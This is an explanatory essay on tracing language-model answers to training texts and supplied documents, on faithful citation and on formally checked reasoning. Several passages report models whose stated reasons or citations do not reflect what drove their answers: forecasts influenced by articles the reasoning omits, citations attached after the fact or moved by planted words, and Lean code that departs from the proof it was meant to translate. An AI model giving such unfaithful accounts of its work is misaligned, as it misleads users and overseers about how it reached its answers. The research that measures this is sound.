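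Some answers may depend on how often words appear together across many texts, rather than on any particular text. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied 32 older models that fill in missing words, in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. Asked where Barack Obama was born, such a model might ignore the word "born" and name the place that appears most often alongside his name. The researchers estimated the effect of these counts from existing data, using a diagram of assumed causes instead of retraining the models, and found that the counts influenced the answers. An association between children, tetracycline and warnings would likewise come from many texts, and none of them would have to give the reason for the warning.

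### Checking influence by retraining

Researchers can test influence scores on models small enough to retrain. For the linear datamodeling score, they train many copies of a model, each on a random part of the data. They add up the influence scores of the texts each copy received, and use the totals to predict which copies will do best on a test text. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 copies of GPT-2, each trained on half of the texts. A good result shows that the method predicts the effect of removing large groups of texts, but it is much weaker evidence that the text with the highest influence score mattered.

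To test the ranking, Ruis and colleagues removed the examples ranked most influential from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. But the fine-tuning dataset was small, so the test does not show that the method would work as well on the billions of texts in a model's original training.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) asked whether influential texts contain what matters for an answer, such as the fact in question. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, controlling which texts each model received, and tested three ways of approximating the Hessian. The influential texts were relevant on average, but many did not contain the fact or grammatical pattern under study. The number of relevant texts and the way they were relevant also differed between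 grammar and factual knowledge.

Many benchmarks instead measure how well a method finds the training texts that express a fact. *Influcoder* (2026) tested methods on finding these texts among 5,473 candidates for each of 66 questions put to Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. Ranking the candidates by shared words put 35% of the right texts in the top 50, while the best method based on gradients put 50% there. These scores are hard to interpret because a text that states a fact may have contributed little to what the model learned, so a method could lose points for correctly ranking it low.

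Repetition also makes attribution harder. If 1,000 pages carry the same warning about tetracycline, removing any one will hardly change the model, though removing all of them might. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that both redundant and distracting texts make attribution less accurate. The best-known facts may therefore be the hardest to trace to an individual source.

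### Leaving documents out

Supplied documents are much easier to test than training texts, because nobody has to retrain anything. A researcher can delete a passage from the prompt and see whether the model is still likely to give the same answer. The leave-one-out score of passage i is:

score of i = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except i)

When two passages contain the same information, removing one at a time can hide their effect. Suppose a model refuses tetracycline with a probability of 90% if it has either or both of two leaflets, and 10% if it has neither. Removing one leaflet leaves the probability at 90%, so each leaflet scores zero.

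*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this by deleting random selections of passages. In the example, the probability is always 90% when the first leaflet is present. When the first is absent, the second leaflet is present half the time, so the probability averages 50%. The first leaflet therefore gets credit for the difference of 40 percentage points, and so does the second.

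ContextCite usually works with single sentences. After each random deletion, it calculates the probability p that the model would still write its original response, then fits a simple formula to the results:

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not, and the fitted number wᵢ is that sentence's score. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the method favours formulas in which most scores are zero, and it therefore needs few deletions. For a response about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to show that two of 98 sentences were mainly responsible.

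Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that led a model to generate a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support the statement. If a model gives the wrong age limit because it misread a sentence in a leaflet, no passage supports the answer, but a contributive method should still identify that sentence. If the answer came from training alone, the method should identify no passage.

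Deciding whether an answer came from a passage or from the model's weights requires a threshold, and choosing one is not simple. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a procedure that gives each of k passages a share of the total positive leave-one-out score. A share of at least 1/k counts as support from the passage instead of from the model's weights. The shares add up to one, so whenever any score is positive, at least one passage must pass, even if deleting it only lowers the probability of the answer from 99% to 98%.

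The results also apply only to the model tested. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted sentences from the same prompts and compared how different models responded. The median agreement score was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. Experiments on an open model therefore can't reliably show what a closed commercial model relied on.

Deleting documents can also expose gaps in a model's stated reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from the material given to a forecasting model. In 460 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

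### A correct source attached afterwards

Many assistants search for documents and then cite them in their answers. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

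Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The first document supplied says the capital is Berlin, and the second praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, the citation is correct. But almost any language model could give this answer without the document, so a reader can't tell from the citation whether the model used it.

Deleting the document doesn't settle it either. A model that had read the answer there could fall back on its memory and still say "Berlin". A better test is to change what the document says:

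| First document | A model that relies on the document | A model that relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Says Berlin | Berlin, citing the document | Berlin, citing the document |
| Deleted | Berlin, from memory | Berlin |
| Says Bonn | Bonn | Berlin |

Only the last row separates the two. A model that normally relies on documents might still reject "Bonn" because the error is obvious, so the altered claim should be plausible. For example, a researcher could change the age limit in the tetracycline leaflet from eight to twelve and ask about a ten-year-old. If the model keeps allowing the drug but cites the leaflet for its age limit, the citation is not a true account of where the limit came from.

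A model may use a supplied document even when it could have answered from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations to identify whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text. When either source would have been enough, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the text. When the text was irrelevant, it attributed 92% to memory, so it was not just detecting that a document was present. A probe is weaker evidence than an intervention, but this result is a reason not to assume that models usually answer from memory and add the citation afterwards when they cite a source for a well-known fact.

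A correct citation is enough for someone who only wants to verify that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model used the cited document to produce its answer, matters when the document might change. If a hospital corrects its leaflet, it needs to know whether the model's advice will change too.

### How easily citations move

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a few words from a cited statement in its answer, added them to a different document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. Because the prompts were designed to elicit such citations, the 57% doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary citations are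 unfaithful, although the abstract can give that impression.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article was still there.

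For relevant documents that the model had not cited before, the citation moved to the planted words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven, but the combined total is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight.

The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another statement. Without planting, the model cited all of them, because the researchers had chosen them for that reason. The rate of 79% to 90% after planting, which counts citations anywhere in the answer, is therefore not evidence that planting caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for the same kind of document probably has the same problem.

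Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None had significantly more faithful citations than the original, and one was slightly worse on the web questions. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. As with hints in a chain of thought, a reward for the right answer doesn't depend on whether the model reports where the answer came from. However, the researchers gave the agents fixed passages, although the agents had been trained to search.

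Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of the moved citations. Once the words are in the episode summary, that document does contain part of the answer, and the model was instructed to answer from the documents. The test also doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful, because the model may have learned about Ledger's role from the article and then chosen its citation in a separate step, by looking for matching words. The test does show that the choice of citation can depend on wording alone, which makes a citation weak evidence of what the model used.

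Citations aren't always correct either, at least in small systems. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a research agent with 4 billion weights and found that the cited source supported the claim only 45% of the time. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised this to 58%. The paper calls this measure "faithfulness", but it only checks whether the source supports the claim.

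Developers can train models to report their sources more accurately by comparing the reports with how the answers change when sources are removed. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model ends its answer with a line listing the supplied information it relied on. This line can leave out something that influenced the answer or name something that did not. The measure is balanced accuracy, on which a model that always listed every document would score only 50%.

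## Systems in which the explanation is part of the computation

A model's list of the documents it used may not match the computation behind its answer, so someone has to check it. The same is true of self-explanations and of a chain of thought that the model can ignore. An alternative is to build a system that derives its answer from the explanation, as MYCIN derived its advice from rules it could print. The explanation then matches part of the computation by design, but errors can still arise in the rest.

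### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a well-known case for this approach. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow, or that its owner keeps secret. Researchers often explain one by fitting a simpler model to its predictions. Rudin argues that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box completely, people could use it instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

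Matching the predictions isn't enough either, because the simpler model may reach them from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model could predict the scores partly from race even if COMPAS used only the other two. Rudin doesn't claim to know that COMPAS uses only those two, since the program is secret.

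She recommends using a model that people can read from the start. Three rules about age and the number of past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those factors, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin also helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance more by interpreting the results and correcting the faults this exposed in the data.

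Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower claim can be exactly true, such as the claim that deleting one sentence from the prompt changes a particular answer. An approximation can also serve a limited purpose, as Sullivan argued about idealisation in science. A model that agrees with COMPAS 90% of the time might help an official decide which groups of cases to audit, but the official can't use it to explain to a particular prisoner why the court refused bail. Rudin accepts that approximations can be useful summaries of a model's predictions, but objects to calling them explanations.

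Her evidence on accuracy mostly concerns data that people have already organised into meaningful quantities, such as age and past crimes. Three rules aren't enough to answer every question a user might type. A readable system for open-ended questions needs far more knowledge, which someone has to supply.

### Cyc and the hybrid proposal

The largest attempt to supply this knowledge by hand is Cyc, which the company Cycorp had been building for about four decades when Lenat and Marcus described it in 2023. Its staff write facts and rules in a formal logic called CycL, check each one by hand, and record the contexts in which it applies.

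Suppose someone asks Cyc whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. If the user asks why, Cyc gives the steps that led to the contradiction. It also logs the source of every fact and rule it used.

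The log guarantees that the conclusion follows from the recorded premises, but not that the premises are true. Most of Cyc's rules hold only by default. For example, parents usually love their children, but some don't. If an argument used six independent rules that each held in 95% of cases, all six would hold in only about 74% of cases. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument, not a proof. Cyc can also find arguments for conflicting answers. In one example, a rule about Spaniards implies that Fred speaks Spanish at home, and a rule about the city of Vitoria implies that he speaks Basque. Cyc prefers the more specific rule. If that rule is false, the answer will be wrong, but a reader can see which rule to correct.

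Cyc may also fail to find conclusions that do follow from its facts. Its general method for proving them was so slow that it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched that method off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one for linear equations and another for balancing chemical equations.

Writing Cyc's tens of millions of rules and assertions took 2,000 person-years. Lenat and Marcus concede that its knowledge is still often too narrow or shallow, and that it handles ordinary language less well than ChatGPT. They therefore propose combining Cyc with a language model. The language model would draft new facts in CycL for Cyc to correct. Cyc would check the language model's claims, work out their consequences and generate common-sense statements for training later models.

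They also want Cyc to explain another system's conclusions. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc started from correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases, and searched for a chain of causes that could account for each one. One chain ran from a mutation, through a protein, to early bone loss. It implied that the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the records.

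Such a prediction is useful evidence about the disease, but the chain was not used to find the statistical link. Similarly, if a language model refuses tetracycline for a child and Cyc then finds an argument about teeth, the argument justifies the refusal but doesn't show what caused it. Cyc's explanation is faithful only when the answer comes from Cyc's own inference.

### Translating a question for a solver

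Some designs use a language model to write the facts and rules for each question, which avoids most of the work of writing them by hand. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu and colleagues had a model write its reasoning partly as a program, which conventional software then ran to get the answer. For the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, the program would calculate the third side as √(5² + 12²) and add the three lengths. The answer comes only from running the program, so changing a number in the program changes the answer accordingly. The method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks, so a faithful calculation need not reduce accuracy on tasks that suit a program.

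*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division for questions about everyday life. A language model turns text into logical statements, and an open-source solver called s(CASP) reasons from them. The solver works backwards from the question, as MYCIN did, and returns its proof as the explanation. If it can't prove the query, it returns a proof of the negated query instead, so a user can also ask why something is not the case.

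The solver needs far fewer reasoning mechanisms than Cyc and can handle rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". Tudor and colleagues describe a chatbot that uses the solver to choose topics. After a conversation about *Titanic*, the chatbot can suggest *Catch Me If You Can*, because Leonardo DiCaprio acted in both films. But the language model supplies some of the links, such as the claim that *Titanic* and a Batman film both have a hero who sacrifices himself. The proof shows that the chatbot used this link, but gives no evidence that the link is true.

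The guarantee starts only after the translation. Suppose a leaflet tells doctors not to give tetracycline to children under eight unless no other drug will cure the infection. A language model has to turn this sentence into a rule, and it might get the exception backwards:

| Rule given to the solver | Six-year-old, another drug will work | Six-year-old, no other drug will work |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the patient is under eight and another drug will work | Refuse | Allow |
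| Refuse if the patient is under eight and no other drug will work | Allow | Refuse |

The first rule matches the leaflet. With the second, the solver infers that the ban does not apply because the patient is six and another drug will work. Each step is valid and the proof records all of them, but the solver allows the drug in the case that the leaflet forbids.

Lenat and Marcus give an example from GPT-3, an older language model. They asked it to translate into CycL a question about whether the listener had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day in 2022. The result looked nearly right, but in the formula the date touched the object, and the person was missing. A solver could correctly search for a date that had touched a blue object and find none, whatever the person had done.

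The solver's proof doesn't explain why the language model chose a particular translation. The model might have misread "unless", or written a rule to fit an answer it already favoured. A remark in the prompt that a friend in a pharmacy approves of the drug could change the rule without appearing in it. To find out, researchers would have to test the translation with the same hints and interventions they use on any other language model output.

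Moving the problem to the translation is still an improvement, because a doctor can compare one written rule with one sentence in a leaflet, and the hospital can then reuse the approved rule for every patient. If the language model writes a new rule for each question, someone has to check every rule.

### Predicting through named concepts

A similar design can explain decisions about images. Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced the concept bottleneck model, which first scores an image for features that people have named and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the features might include bone spurs, and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. If a doctor sees that the model has wrongly detected a spur, she can correct the score and get a new prediction.

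To train such a model, people usually have to label many images with every concept as well as the final answer. The design guarantees that the image affects the answer only through the concept scores, and Koh and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks. But the design doesn't explain how the network recognises a spur in the pixels, and it doesn't guarantee that a score contains only information about the concept it is named after.

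*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) found that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. For example, a network might give a bone spur a score of 0.90 in X-rays from a local clinic and 0.95 in X-rays from a specialist hospital, where patients tend to have worse arthritis. The part of the model that predicts severity can then learn to treat 0.95 as a sign of the hospital. A doctor would see a confident detection in both cases and would not know that the hospital had affected the prediction.

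Rounding each score to yes or no would stop this leak, but it would also discard the network's uncertainty about faint spurs. Accuracy could fall if the named concepts leave out something that matters. To recover that accuracy without leakage, a developer has to find the missing concept, name it and label it.

### What a machine-checked proof shows

Mathematics allows the strictest version of the solver approach. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks every step. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps or extra assumptions, the conclusion follows from the formal definitions and axioms. Readers must still check that the formal theorem means what its title suggests, as with the rule from the leaflet.

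On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

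Later assessments are mixed. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by the time of Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland was concerned about the majority that did not. He expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven notable, but only one had a Lean proof.

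A Lean proof doesn't establish that the accompanying manuscript is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof even though the argument the model was supposed to translate was wrong.

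In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code. One step in the paper controls a function using four additional derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean version needs five, so its result is weaker. For another step, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. These findings don't show that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

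The usual procedure makes such mismatches likely. A model revises its Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts that the code proves the theorem. This test doesn't reward the model for preserving the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model must depart from it to succeed. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts. Mathematicians can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, as these three did, though they found the work very slow.

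Neither the manuscript nor the Lean proof records how the model found a result. For the ten earlier results that OpenAI released in August 2026, people first used the model to prepare the manuscript, and the same model then formalised each argument. According to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking. This narration is stated reasoning, which Lean doesn't check. The October release included abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

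OpenAI stated that the model produced nearly every October paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model and reproduce the results. A Lean proof can't show whether the model worked alone, because the same code would pass even if the model had a lot of help.

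A valid proof supports the theorem however the model found it, but it may be of little use to a reader. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof could have assured him that the theorem was true, but it could not have helped him understand why.

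### Beside general language models

General language models can now solve hard problems without building the answer from a formal explanation. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and had no access to code or mathematical software. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, by contrast, combined a neural network with a symbolic system.

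Developers can still use a formal system to check what a general model has found. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. If those figures are right, the check added about a fifth to the time. Such a check takes much less work than writing a knowledge base by hand, but it applies only where someone can state the problem precisely.

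Marcus argued in 2025 that language models were increasingly relying on symbolic tools such as code interpreters, which he took as support for hybrid systems. A tool makes the answer more reliable if the model uses its result, but most general models can ignore it. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own result instead of a rigged tool's, a log of the tool's calculation would not have explained the model's answer.

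Developers can restore the guarantee by forcing the system to output whatever the solver returns. The system can then answer only questions that someone has formalised. Before it could advise on tetracycline, someone would have to decide how severe an infection must be to outweigh the damage to teeth, and write that decision as a rule. A general language model answers without such a rule and usually gives a reason.
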